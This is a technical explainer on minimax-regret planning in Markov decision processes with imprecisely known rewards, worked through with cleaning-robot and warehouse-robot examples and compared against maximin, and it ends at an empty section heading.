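# Minimax regret for decision processes with imprecisely specified rewards

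## Planning when the reward function is only partly known

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing when a fact that matters to the choice is unknown. For each possible value of that fact, an option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. In planning, the unknown fact is often the goal itself. A planner (a program that works out how a system should act over many steps) may have an accurate model of what its actions do but only rough information about how much its users value the results. Minimax regret then selects the course of action whose largest regret across the goals that are still possible is smallest.

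### Markov decision processes and occupancy frequencies

Planners usually state such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A start distribution α gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to every state-action pair, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and its value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards.

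In a toy example, a cleaning robot works in a flat with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen. At each step it either cleans the room it is in or drives to the other one, and driving always succeeds. The robot starts in the hall. Driving has a reward of −1 in either direction, and a step of cleaning has a reward of h in the hall and k in the kitchen. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

One way to find a policy's value is to follow it through time and add up the rewards. Another is to count how often the policy takes each action in each state, discounting later visits, and only then bring in the rewards. These counts are the policy's occupancy frequencies: f(s, a) is the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ times the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. Every such visit earns γᵗ r(s, a), so collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

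value = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a) = r·f,

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. For a fixed policy, f is a fixed list of numbers, and the value is linear in the reward. Three policies for the robot look like this:

| Policy | Clean hall | Leave hall | Clean kitchen | Leave kitchen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10h |
| Drive to the kitchen and stay | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9k − 1 |
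| Drive back and forth | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | −10 |

Not every list of non-negative numbers describes a policy. The frequencies have to balance, in the way that water entering a junction balances water leaving it. For every state s,

Σ f(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′),

where the sum on the left runs over the actions a and the sum on the right over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the total discounted time spent in s. The right side is the probability of starting there plus the discounted inflow from everywhere else, s itself included. For the kitchen under the second policy the equation reads 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9). Adding up the equations for all states shows that the frequencies of any policy sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

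These constraints are linear, so the valid frequencies form a polytope, a region with flat faces, as Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, writes it out. With a known reward, planning means maximising the linear function r·f over that region, an ordinary linear program. The policy comes back out of the solution by division: in state s it takes action a with probability f(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. (At a state that the policy never reaches the ratio has no meaning, and the choice of action there makes no difference.)

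We lose nothing by working with frequencies, even if policies may depend on the whole history. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the start and follows either the first or the second policy from then on. Its frequencies are the averages of the two rows: 5, 0.5, 4.5 and 0. A robot without a memory, which leaves the hall with probability 1/11 at each step and stays in the kitchen once there, has the same frequencies and therefore the same value under every reward. Xu uses the general version of this fact to restrict attention to policies that depend only on the current state.

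The polytope of frequencies depends on P, γ and α but not on r. Uncertainty about rewards therefore affects only the value of the planner's options, not which options are available.

### Why rewards are hard to write down

Engineers can often estimate transition probabilities from data, and the same estimates serve every user of a system. But rewards vary from user to user, and nobody can observe them directly except in a few settings with an objective score. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier 2012, first presented in 2009) gives three reasons why rewards are hard to specify.

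People find it hard to turn preferences into numbers. Most users of the robot could say that the kitchen matters more than the hall, but few could say how much more. The best plan depends on the difference, because driving to the kitchen is worthwhile only if 9k − 1 exceeds 10h.

Specifying the reward also takes a great many numbers, one for each state-action pair. In one of Regan and Boutilier's test problems, a data centre shifts computing resources between servers as demand changes. Even with only two servers, three units of resource and three levels of demand, the problem has 90 states and 10 actions, hence 900 pairs. The numbers involve no human judgement, but computing the value of an allocation to a server still requires heavy optimisation and simulation. The task is somewhat easier if the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on a few features of the state, because the user has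 to supply only those terms.

Another difficulty is that people confuse the immediate reward of an action with its long-term value, since a state can seem good because it leads to other good states. Suppose that k is 5. The drive to the kitchen has an immediate reward of −1, but the cleaning that follows is worth 45 after discounting, so a user who rates the drive by where it leads might put it at 44. A planner that took this figure as the immediate reward would count 44 for every trip to the kitchen. Driving there once and staying to clean would then appear to be worth 44 + 45 = 89, while driving back and forth would appear to be worth about 227, so the robot would keep driving and never clean.

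Regan and Boutilier address the first two difficulties but acknowledge that their model does not handle the third. They suggest that users compare whole courses of action instead, which would separate reward from value but require more thought.

### The feasible reward set

When a full reward function is too difficult to specify, the planner can work with what is known. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) defines an imprecise-reward MDP (IRMDP) as an MDP in which a set R of reward functions replaces the single function r. Each member of this feasible reward set is a reward hypothesis, a reward function consistent with everything known so far. Exactly one of them is the actual reward function, and it stays the same at every step.

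The reward functions in R have no probabilities attached. A Bayesian planner would put a prior over them and maximise expected value, but reward functions are complicated enough that a sensible prior is hard to construct, and bounds are usually easier to obtain. The planner must also choose a policy without observing any rewards. Xu does not allow the policy to adapt to realised rewards, and in Regan and Boutilier's model the planner learns about rewards by asking questions, which can concern any state-action pair, including those the system has never visited.

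R is usually a bounded polytope, the set of all r that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. If R were unbounded, a policy's shortfall could be infinite. Linear inequalities suffice because the common sources of information about rewards all produce them.

Experts can supply bounds on the rewards. Someone who knows the flat might say that a step of cleaning in the kitchen is worth at most 6, which gives k ≤ 6. If the same person also says that k is at least 2 and h is between 0 and 5, R is a rectangle in the plane of h and k. An expert may also know the general shape of the rewards without knowing any of the values. In the data-centre problem, for example, Regan and Boutilier assume that a server never gets less utility from more resources, and each such comparison adds a linear inequality.

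The user's answers to questions narrow the set of possible rewards. A bound query is a yes-or-no question that asks whether the reward of one state-action pair is at least a stated number. For example, if the question is "Is a step of cleaning in the kitchen worth at least 4?", a yes implies k ≥ 4 and a no implies k ≤ 4. Decision analysts use the standard gamble to turn this numerical question into a choice. The user picks between a certain step of kitchen cleaning and a lottery that pays an outcome worth 6 with probability 2/3 and an outcome worth 0 otherwise. The lottery is worth 4 on average, so a user who prefers the certain option shows that k is at least 4. If the user cannot decide, k presumably lies within some small margin of 4. The method requires two reference outcomes whose worth is already settled.

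Direct comparisons also constrain the rewards. If the user prefers a step of cleaning in the kitchen to one in the hall, then k ≥ h. This inequality relates two unknown rewards, whereas a bound query limits only one.

Inferring constraints on the reward from observed behaviour requires the extra assumption that the person acted optimally. If the person's policy has frequencies f and is optimal for their reward r, then r·f ≥ r·g for the frequencies g of every other policy. Once f and g are known, each inequality is linear in r. Suppose the owner of the flat steers the robot by hand to the kitchen and leaves it there. Comparing this policy with staying in the hall gives 9k − 1 ≥ 10h. Comparing it with driving back and forth gives 9k − 1 ≥ −10, which adds nothing because k is already known to be at least 2.

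For the flat itself this result adds little, because if the owner chose optimally, copying the owner is optimal. The inequality becomes useful when the planner faces a different problem with the same rewards, such as a flat where the drive takes longer. It still depends on the owner having chosen optimally. If the owner was acting out of habit, the true reward may lie outside R, and a guarantee that covers only the members of R may not apply to it. A mistaken answer to a bound query causes the same problem. Regan and Boutilier list noisy answers among the unsolved problems.

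With only the expert's bounds and the answer k ≥ 4, the robot's planner can rule out driving back and forth, which is worth −10 under every reward hypothesis. Staying in the hall is worth between 0 and 50, and moving to the kitchen between 35 and 53. At h = 5 and k = 4 the hall is better by 15, but at h = 0 the kitchen is better by at least 35. No policy is best throughout R, so the planner needs either a criterion for choosing one or another question to ask.

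Rewards can be imprecise even when no user is involved. Xu mentions route planning with uncertain road lengths, and shrinking a huge MDP by merging its states into groups. An analyst may know how the system moves between groups but not the reward for visiting one, because that depends on what happens inside the group.

### Where the criterion came from

Minimax regret was proposed before it was used in planning. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the act whose worst possible income is highest. Leonard Savage replaced income with loss, which *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) defines as the gap between an act's income and the best income available to someone who knew the true state of the world. The rule is then to choose the act whose greatest loss is smallest. Savage proposed this rule without endorsing it as a general principle, and credited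 Wald with more than foreshadowing it.

In Savage's version, the decision-maker knows what the outcomes are worth but is unsure about the world. Boutilier and several co-authors studied the reverse case, where the worth of outcomes is uncertain, in work on preference elicitation, which means questioning users about what they want. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013), presented in 2001, is an early example. It breaks a utility function into a sum of small factors with unknown trade-off weights between them. The user's answers place linear constraints on these weights, and regret guides the choice of questions.

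*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) gives a fuller treatment for one-shot decisions, such as choosing a product configuration for a customer whose utility function lies within known bounds. In a small example with five permissible configurations, the most the customer could lose by accepting each one ranges from 7 to 18, and the minimax-regret choice is the configuration with 7. Researchers in robust optimisation were already applying the same criterion to shortest-path and facility-location problems with uncertain data, but they had not systematically used it to decide what to find out next.

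Two groups extended minimax regret to MDPs in 2009. Regan and Boutilier came to it from elicitation, where they wanted to find good policies with as few questions as possible. Most earlier work on imprecise MDPs had instead maximised the worst-case value, usually treating the transition probabilities as uncertain. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor started from situations in which people judge a strategy by comparing it with others. Xu's thesis, which includes material from their joint paper, gives the example of a fund manager whose task is to beat the market, where the same growth can count as a triumph or a disaster depending on how everyone else did.

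Regret here compares policies under one fixed reward hypothesis, and no learning takes place. In online learning, the word instead refers to a comparison between the reward that an algorithm gathers while it learns and what the best strategy would have earned. Boutilier and colleagues define regret by the decision system's uncertainty about the user's utility, so it does not refer to a feeling. Savage avoided the word because it seemed to him "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out about the loss.

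## Regret, maximum regret and minimax regret

When no policy is best under every reward hypothesis, the planner has to compare what each policy would lose under the different hypotheses. Suppose a warehouse robot has three policies: A drives fast, B drives slowly and handles the goods with care, and C is a compromise. The planner does not know whether the users want speed (reward function r₁), care (r₂) or some of each, so the feasible reward set R is the line segment between r₁ and r₂, which contains every mixture q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂ with q between 0 and 1.

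| Policy | Value under r₁ | Value under r₂ | Regret under r₁ | Regret under r₂ | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B (careful) | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C (compromise) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Under r₁, the best value is 10 and C earns 3.5, so its regret is 6.5. Under r₂, the best value is 4 and C's regret is 0.5.

### The definitions

Let F be the set of all valid occupancy frequencies, so that f and g in F can stand for policies. The regret of f under a reward r is

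R(f, r) = max{r·g : g ∈ F} − r·f,

the value of the best policy for r minus the value of f. Regret is never negative, because f is itself one of the candidates in the maximum, and it is zero exactly when f is optimal for r. (With brackets after it, the letter R means regret. On its own it means the feasible reward set. Regan and Boutilier use it both ways.)

Pairwise maximum regret compares f with one fixed rival g:

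PMR(f, g, R) = max{r·g − r·f : r ∈ R}.

This is the most by which g can outperform f under any feasible reward. The order of the policies matters, since B can beat A by at most 3, while A can beat B by as much as 10. A negative value means that g is worse than f under every reward in R. In the flat with the cleaning robot, for example, driving back and forth always earns at least 10 less than staying in the hall.

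The maximum regret of f is its largest regret over the whole feasible reward set:

MR(f, R) = max{R(f, r) : r ∈ R} = max{PMR(f, g, R) : g ∈ F}.

The two expressions are equal because both take the maximum, over all pairs of reward and rival policy, of the rival's value minus the value of f. One maximises over rivals first and then over rewards, and the other reverses the order. The reward at which the maximum occurs is the witness reward of f. It is r₂ for policy A, and r₁ for B and C.

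Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves:

MMR(R) = min{MR(f, R) : f ∈ F}.

A policy that achieves the minimax regret is called a minimax-regret policy, and Xu proves that at least one always exists. If the warehouse robot can choose only among A, B and C, the minimax-regret choice is A, which has the lowest maximum regret of the three, 3. A planner that maximised worst-case return would choose C instead, because it earns 3.5 whatever the users want. But F also contains randomised policies, some of which have a maximum regret below 3.

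### The adversary and the guarantee

Regan and Boutilier describe minimax regret as a game between the planner and an imaginary adversary. The planner chooses a policy f. The adversary sees it, picks the reward in R that makes the regret of f largest, and follows the best policy for that reward. The planner's loss is the difference between the values of the two policies under that reward. If the planner chooses A, the adversary picks r₂ and follows B, and the planner loses 3. If the planner chooses C, the adversary picks r₁ and follows A, and the planner loses 6.5. A planner that foresees these replies chooses a minimax-regret policy.

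The adversary is a way of finding the worst case, and it doesn't assume that the users are hostile. It must compare both policies under the same reward function, so a policy isn't penalized for doing badly under a reward function that lets no policy do well.

The planner gets a guarantee from this calculation. Suppose that the chosen policy f has maximum regret δ. Then for every feasible reward r and every policy g,

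r·g − r·f ≤ δ.

A planner who has computed a policy's maximum regret, δ, knows that no other policy has an expected value more than δ higher under any feasible reward. A minimax-regret policy is one for which δ is as small as possible.

Because δ is a difference, the same regret can be mild or severe depending on how much reward was available. Policy A has a maximum regret of 3, which is small compared with the 10 it earns if the users want speed. If they want care, however, a regret of 3 leaves A with a quarter of what B would have earned. In addition, r₁ and r₂ must measure reward in the same unit, or a regret of 3 under one could not be ranked against 6.5 under the other.

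### Why the worst case lies at a vertex

The table lists regrets only for r₁ and r₂, although R also contains infinitely many mixtures of them. These two columns are enough because every policy's regret is largest at a vertex (a corner) of R, and R is a line segment whose vertices are its ends, r₁ and r₂.

To see why, write V*(r) for the best value that any policy can achieve under r. In the warehouse, the values of A, B and C under the mixture with weight q on r₁ are 1 + 9q, 4 − 4q and 3.5, so

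V*(q) = max{1 + 9q, 4 − 4q, 3.5}.

B is the best policy up to q = 1/8, C is best from there to q = 5/18, and A is best beyond that. As q increases, V* falls, stays flat and then rises. It is convex, meaning that it only bends upwards, because it is the maximum of several straight lines. A policy's regret is V* minus the policy's own value. Since that value is a straight line in q, subtracting it leaves a convex function. The regret of C, for instance, starts at 0.5 when q = 0, falls to zero at q = 1/8, stays there until q = 5/18 and then climbs to 6.5 at q = 1.

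The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Every reward r in a bounded polytope is a weighted average of the vertices v₁, …, vₖ, with weights λᵢ that add up to 1. Convexity then gives

R(f, r) ≤ λ₁ R(f, v₁) + … + λₖ R(f, vₖ) ≤ the largest R(f, vᵢ),

so no reward inside R can produce more regret than the worst vertex. Xu proves this as a lemma on the way to an algorithm.

In the flat, the bounds 0 ≤ h ≤ 5 and 4 ≤ k ≤ 6 on the rewards for cleaning the hall and the kitchen form a rectangle with four corners. Staying in the hall has its maximum regret, 53, at h = 0 and k = 6, where it earns nothing and moving to the kitchen would have earned 53. Moving to the kitchen has its maximum regret, 15, at h = 5 and k = 4. Four corners are easy to check, but separate bounds on n rewards produce 2ⁿ corners, which is one reason larger problems are hard.

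### Why randomising helps

Suppose that the warehouse planner chooses A with probability p and C otherwise. Under any one reward, the regret of this mixture is the average of the two regrets:

- under r₁ it is 6.5(1 − p)
- under r₂ it is 3p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 2.5p.

Raising p lowers the regret under r₁ and raises it under r₂. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/3, where both are 13/6, or about 2.17. By the vertex property, no mixture of r₁ and r₂ can give a higher regret, so randomising reduces the maximum regret from 3 to about 2.17.

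The improvement is possible because A and C have different witness rewards, and the adversary must pick a single reward, so it cannot fully exploit both policies. If it picks r₂ to exploit A, the probability on C adds almost no regret, and if it picks r₁ to exploit C, the probability on A adds none.

C belongs in the best mixture even though B is the best policy under r₂. Mixing A with B lowers the maximum regret only to 30/13, about 2.31. Moving a little probability from A to B reduces regret under r₂ at a rate of 3 and adds regret under r₁ at a rate of 10. For C, the rates are 2.5 and 6.5, so C adds less regret under r₁ for each unit it removes under r₂. According to a result of Xu, the planner can always build a minimax-regret policy by mixing deterministic policies that are each optimal for at least one feasible reward. C qualifies because it is optimal for values of q between 1/8 and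 5/18, though not under r₁ or r₂.

All this assumes that the adversary does not see the result of the random draw. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014), in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, state this assumption explicitly in a model where the adversary knows the planner's probabilities but not the policy drawn. An adversary who also saw the draw would win 3 whenever the draw produced A and 6.5 whenever it produced C. The average would be 4.17, which is worse for the planner than always using A. The assumption is natural for uncertain rewards because what the users want does not depend on the robot's random numbers.

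However, the guarantee is weaker in one respect, because 2.17 is an average over the draw. One time in three the robot gets policy C, and if speed is what matters, its regret is then 6.5. Someone who will deploy the robot only once might reasonably prefer A, whose bound of 3 does not depend on a draw.

Randomising also lowers the maximum regret in the flat, from 15 to about 11.7. At the start, the robot chooses to stay in the hall with probability 15/68 and to move to the kitchen otherwise, which equalises the regrets at the two worst corners. As before, a memoryless policy can replace this initial draw. Under that policy, the robot leaves the hall with probability 53/203 (about 0.26) at each step and then stays in the kitchen.

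Randomising can lower maximum regret. In a one-step example by Xu, one action earns between 0 and 3 and the other between 1 and 2. Either action alone has a maximum regret of 2, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss has a maximum regret of 1. Mastin and colleagues derive limits on the gain for combinatorial problems such as choosing a route. There is also a simple limit based on the number of vertices. If R has k vertices, the best randomised policy's maximum regret is at least 1/k of the best deterministic policy's. To prove this, suppose a randomised policy has maximum regret M. Its average regret over the k vertices is at most M. At least one deterministic policy in the mixture has an average no higher than that, so its k regrets add up to at most kM. None of them is negative, so the largest is also at most kM. The warehouse problem has two vertices, so randomising could at best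 have halved the maximum regret of 3.

### Minimax regret as the value of perfect information

The minimax-regret planner uses no probabilities over rewards, but letting the adversary randomise too gives its solution an exact counterpart in terms of priors.

Suppose that the adversary chooses a probability qᵢ for each vertex vᵢ of R instead of picking a single reward. As long as the planner moves first, this gives the adversary no extra power, because an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest of them. So

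MMR(R) = minimum over f of the maximum over q of Σ qᵢ R(f, vᵢ).

The sum is linear in the adversary's probabilities. It is also linear in the planner's frequencies, since f enters each regret only through the term −vᵢ·f. Both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. Under these conditions John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and the order of the moves makes no difference:

MMR(R) = maximum over q of the minimum over f of Σ qᵢ R(f, vᵢ).

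Now the adversary announces a prior and the planner responds to it. Let r̄ = Σ qᵢ vᵢ be the average reward function under that prior. The expected regret of a policy f is then

Σ qᵢ V*(vᵢ) − r̄·f.

The planner has no influence over the first term, so the best response is to plan as if r̄ were the actual reward, which earns V*(r̄). The expected regret that remains is

Σ qᵢ V*(vᵢ) − V*(r̄).

The first term is the average value that the planner would achieve if it could learn the reward before choosing a policy. The second is the highest average value it can achieve without learning the reward. Decision analysts call the difference the expected value of perfect information, which is the most it is worth paying, on average, to learn the reward. Minimax regret is therefore the largest expected value of perfect information about the reward under any prior over R. The adversary gains nothing by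 also putting probability on rewards inside R, because under any prior a minimax-regret policy has an expected regret of at most MMR(R), and the expected value of perfect information cannot exceed the expected regret of any policy.

The second half of this derivation is standard in optimisation under uncertainty. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, works with costs instead of rewards, so the signs are reversed. The paper defines regret as the expected loss from acting on the average cost, which for a linear objective equals the expected value of perfect information. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) uses the same difference and also calls it "Bayesian regret". Aldridge explains that information has no value if the best decision would be the same whatever the costs turned out to be, and that its value grows with how strongly the best decision responds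 to the costs.

For the warehouse robot, a prior is just a probability for r₁, with the rest on r₂:

| Probability of r₁ | Average value if the reward is known | Best average value if it is not | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 4.60 | 3.60 (B) | 1.00 |
| 5/18 | 5.67 | 3.50 (A or C) | 2.17 |
| 1/2 | 7.00 | 5.50 (A) | 1.50 |
| 9/10 | 9.40 | 9.10 (A) | 0.30 |

The value of perfect information is small when the planner is already fairly sure of the reward. It peaks at a probability of 5/18, where A and C tie, and is exactly 17/3 − 7/2 = 13/6 there. This equals the maximum regret of the mixture of A and C, which confirms that no other policy, randomised or not, has a lower maximum regret. For any belief about the users that rules out everything outside R, asking them for the full reward function is worth at most 13/6 to the planner on average.

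A prior over r₁ and r₂ differs from a reward function that mixes them. If the adversary announced the single reward 5/18 r₁ + 13/18 r₂, the planner would choose A or C, which are both optimal for it, and would have no regret. If the adversary instead announces a lottery between r₁ and r₂ with those weights as probabilities, each policy has the same average value, but the planner is now compared with a policy chosen after the outcome of the lottery is known, which accounts for the entire regret of 13/6.

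*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the order of play matters if regret is measured as the shortfall from the best policy for the prior, which is also chosen without knowing the true hypothesis. A planner that sees the prior before choosing a policy can always reduce this regret to zero, but a planner that must choose first generally cannot. The two orders therefore give different results whenever R contains two hypotheses with no optimal policy in common, and minimax regret then has no counterpart in terms of priors.

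With the usual standard, the result extends to problems in which the system also learns while it acts. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) includes a proof for finite sets of possible environments. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) also covers infinite sets, if the set is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and regret is bounded and changes continuously with the environment. An imprecise-reward MDP has infinitely many reward hypotheses, but the vertex property reduces them to a finite number, so the proof for finite sets is enough.

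Statisticians call the adversary's best choice a least favourable prior. Lim and Park (2026) stress in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that it is not a belief that anyone holds, since it depends on the criterion and the available options. In the warehouse example, if the robot could not carry out C, the least favourable prior would put 3/13 on r₁ instead of 5/18, although nothing about the users would have changed.

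A policy that is optimal for this prior may not minimise maximum regret, as *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* also warns. At 5/18, A and C are equally good, but on their own they have maximum regrets of 3 and 6.5. Only the mixture with weights 2/3 and 1/3 reduces the maximum to 13/6. Its regret is the same under r₁ and r₂, so the adversary gains nothing by favouring either. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) connects the existence of such an equalising policy, one that is also optimal for some prior, to the condition that the order of moves does not matter. When R has more vertices, the regrets need to be equal only at the vertices that have positive probability under the least favourable prior. In the flat, the best policy has a regret of about 11.7 at two corners of the rectangle, and 7.7 and 0.7 at the others.

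Despite the link to perfect information, a minimax-regret planner may not value every partial answer. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, recounts that Savage turned to regret because a decision-maker who maximises worst-case income might ignore even extensive information, and that Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. More recently, *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) nevertheless uses a least favourable prior to value incomplete evidence. It defines an "A-value" for deciding whether to collect more data after a first study, which is the break-even cost of a follow-up under that prior, updated on the first study.

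## How it differs from maximising worst-case return

A planner that maximises its worst-case return guards against low returns, not large shortfalls. The maximin value of a feasible reward set R is

MMN(R) = max{min{r·f : r ∈ R} : f ∈ F},

the highest expected return that a policy can guarantee whichever reward hypothesis is true. A policy that achieves it is a maximin policy. Regan and Boutilier use this definition for imprecise rewards.

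For the warehouse robot whose users want speed (r₁), care (r₂) or a mixture, the worst-case return is 1 for the fast policy A, 0 for the careful policy B and 3.5 for the compromise C, so C is the maximin policy. Randomising cannot improve on C, because under the mixed reward with weight 0.2 on r₁, A earns 2.8, B 3.2 and C 3.5, and any mixture that includes A or B therefore earns less than 3.5. The minimax-regret policy is A or, if the planner may randomise, A with probability 2/3 and C otherwise. That mixture earns 7.83 on average if the users want speed but only 1.83 if they want care.

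A maximin planner ranks policies only by their lowest return. If R consists of separate bounds on each reward, every policy does worst when each reward is at its lower bound, because occupancy frequencies are never negative. The planner therefore solves the MDP with those rewards, and the upper bounds have no effect.

Suppose a step of cleaning is known to be worth exactly 3 in the hall and between 2 and 6 in the kitchen. Staying in the hall earns the robot 30, while moving to the kitchen earns between 17 and 53. The maximin planner stays in the hall because 30 is more than 17, and would still stay if a step in the kitchen could be worth up to 60. The regret planner moves because it could lose at most 13 by moving, compared with 23 by staying. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, works through the same structure with two medical treatments whose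 average outcomes each lie in a known interval. If everyone must receive the same treatment, maximin selects the interval with the higher lower end, while minimax regret selects the one with the higher midpoint.

### Shifting one reward hypothesis

What a regret planner ignores is the overall level of return under each hypothesis. Suppose someone lowers r₁ by 0.5 for every state-action pair, and γ is 0.9. The frequencies of any policy sum to 10, so the value of every policy under r₁ falls by 5. The best value falls by 5 too, and all the regrets stay the same. The maximin choice among the three policies may nevertheless change:

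| Change to the values | Lowest value of A | Lowest value of B | Lowest value of C | Maximin choice | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | C | A |
| Subtract 5 under r₁ | 1 | −5 | −1.5 | A | A |
| Subtract 1,000 under r₂ | −999 | −996 | −996.5 | B | A |

In the last row, every policy does worst under r₂. The maximin planner therefore chooses B, the best policy for r₂, as if r₁ did not exist. Yet subtracting 1,000 has not changed which policy is better under either hypothesis, or by how much. (Subtracting the same constant under both hypotheses changes neither criterion's choice.)

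Such shifts can enter a reward function unnoticed. Engineers sometimes add potential-based shaping to a reward function to make learning faster. They assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and add

γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for taking action a in state s, where the sum runs over the next states s′. To find the effect on a policy's value, multiply this term by f(s, a) and add up over all pairs. Each Φ(s) is then multiplied by the discounted inflow into s minus the total discounted time spent in s. By the balance equations, that difference is −α(s), so the value of every policy changes by the same amount, −Σ α(s) Φ(s).

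In the flat, let the potential be 5 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen. Shaping then subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each step spent cleaning the hall and 5 from the reward for each drive out of the hall, and adds 4.5 to the reward for each drive out of the kitchen. Staying in the hall, moving to the kitchen and driving back and forth all lose 5 in total. This loss depends on where the robot starts, so the result requires a fixed start distribution. If one reward hypothesis includes a shaping term and another does not, that term can change the maximin policy, although it doesn't change any policy's regret.

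Users cannot establish a reward function's zero point by comparing whole policies. A preference for f over g implies r·f ≥ r·g, and adding a constant to both sides does not change the inequality. Worst-case return is meaningful only if the planner has a zero point that is the same under every reward hypothesis, such as one set by the reference outcomes of a standard gamble.

Regret depends on the scale of each reward function. Multiplying r₂ by 10 raises A's maximum regret to 30 and leaves C's at 6.5, so the deterministic minimax-regret choice changes from A to C, while the maximin choice changes from C to A. Both criteria need a common unit of reward, but only maximin also needs a common zero.

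### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

Whether a planner should ignore the level of return depends partly on whether the planner can change it. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) considers a disaster scenario in which every option is very costly and the choice between them makes almost no difference. A planner who minimises the worst cost then chooses entirely by tiny differences within that scenario. The last row of the table is a similar case, because B returns 0.5 more than C under r₂ but 10 less than A under r₁.

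Anderson and Zachary's practical example is planning electricity generation in Britain. In one possible future, homes are heated by hydrogen, which would require expensive new infrastructure however much generating capacity the planners build. The cost of that infrastructure is hard to estimate, yet it could determine which capacity has the lowest worst-case cost. Regret is the difference between the cost of the chosen capacity and the cost of the best capacity for the same future, so the infrastructure cost cancels.

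*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) reports a related effect in monetary policy. It compares a rule that allows for statistical uncertainty about the worst case with one that treats the estimates as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty reduced average worst-case loss only from 103.8 to 101.0, but average worst-case regret from 49.5 to 26.5. For loss, the worst case was at the same extreme of the admissible models in 98 percent of the simulated draws, which the paper links to a constant in the loss. For regret, the worst case was away from the extremes in 75 percent of draws.

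Minimax regret still penalises a disaster in full if some policy could have avoided it. Suppose fast driving smashed valuable goods, so that A earned −999 under r₂ while B and C still earned 4 and 3.5. A's regret would be 1,003, and the deterministic minimax-regret choice would be C, the same as the maximin choice.

Anderson and Zachary also compare the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gives an average cost of 0.343, and minimising maximum regret gives 0.329. The lowest average that any rule could achieve is 0.325, so the regret planner does almost as well as one who knows that the scenarios are equally likely. However, a maximin planner is trying to reduce the worst cost rather than the average.

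Maximin makes most sense when the planner's return must not fall below a certain level. Suppose the warehouse operator runs a large fleet of these robots and needs an average return of 3 to cover its costs. C is the only one of the three policies that covers them under both r₁ and r₂. A earns only 1 if the users want care, but the regret planner accepts this because A falls at most 3 short of the best policy, whereas C could fall 6.5 short. That limit on regret is of little use to an operator who would go bankrupt on a return of 1.

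The operator can combine the two aims by setting a minimum return and minimising maximum regret among the policies that meet it. Requiring r·f ≥ 3 at every vertex of R, for example, adds linear constraints on the frequencies. In the warehouse, this assigns A to a fifth of the robots and C to the rest, with a maximum regret of 5.2. The operator needs to know the required minimum in advance, whereas a maximin planner finds the highest minimum that any policy can guarantee.

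Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that worst-case planning may produce a policy that is mediocre under every possible reward. In their machine-maintenance example, the policy that is cheapest for the best-guess running costs has an expected cost of 16.79 at those costs and 29.28 in the worst case. The policy with the lowest worst-case cost reduces the worst-case figure to 25.68 but raises the best-guess figure to 18.76. Their algorithm computes all the efficient compromises between the two, so the planner can see how much each improvement in the worst case raises the best-guess cost before choosing.

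The choice between the two criteria depends largely on what the rewards measure. If they are amounts of money, the same loss may well hurt more when little was available, and regret does not reflect this. If they already measure how much the users value the results, equal losses are equally bad, and giving extra weight to losses in poor conditions would count the same hardship twice.

### When the two criteria agree

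The two criteria select the same policies if the optimal value is the same under every reward hypothesis, a case that *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) singles out. If this common value is V, the regret of f under r is V − r·f, and its maximum over r ∈ R is V minus the lowest value of f. Minimising the maximum regret is therefore the same as maximising the lowest value. If R is a polytope, it is enough for the optimal value to be the same at every vertex, because the highest regret and the lowest value of any policy both occur at vertices.

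Maximin becomes minimax regret if, for each vertex reward, we subtract the best value any policy can achieve from every policy's value. In the example, this means subtracting 10 from the values under r₁ and 4 from those under r₂. The results are the negated regrets: 0 and −3 for A, −10 and 0 for B, and −6.5 and −0.5 for C. A planner that maximises the worst of these chooses A or, if it may randomise, A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

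### Criteria that use a prior

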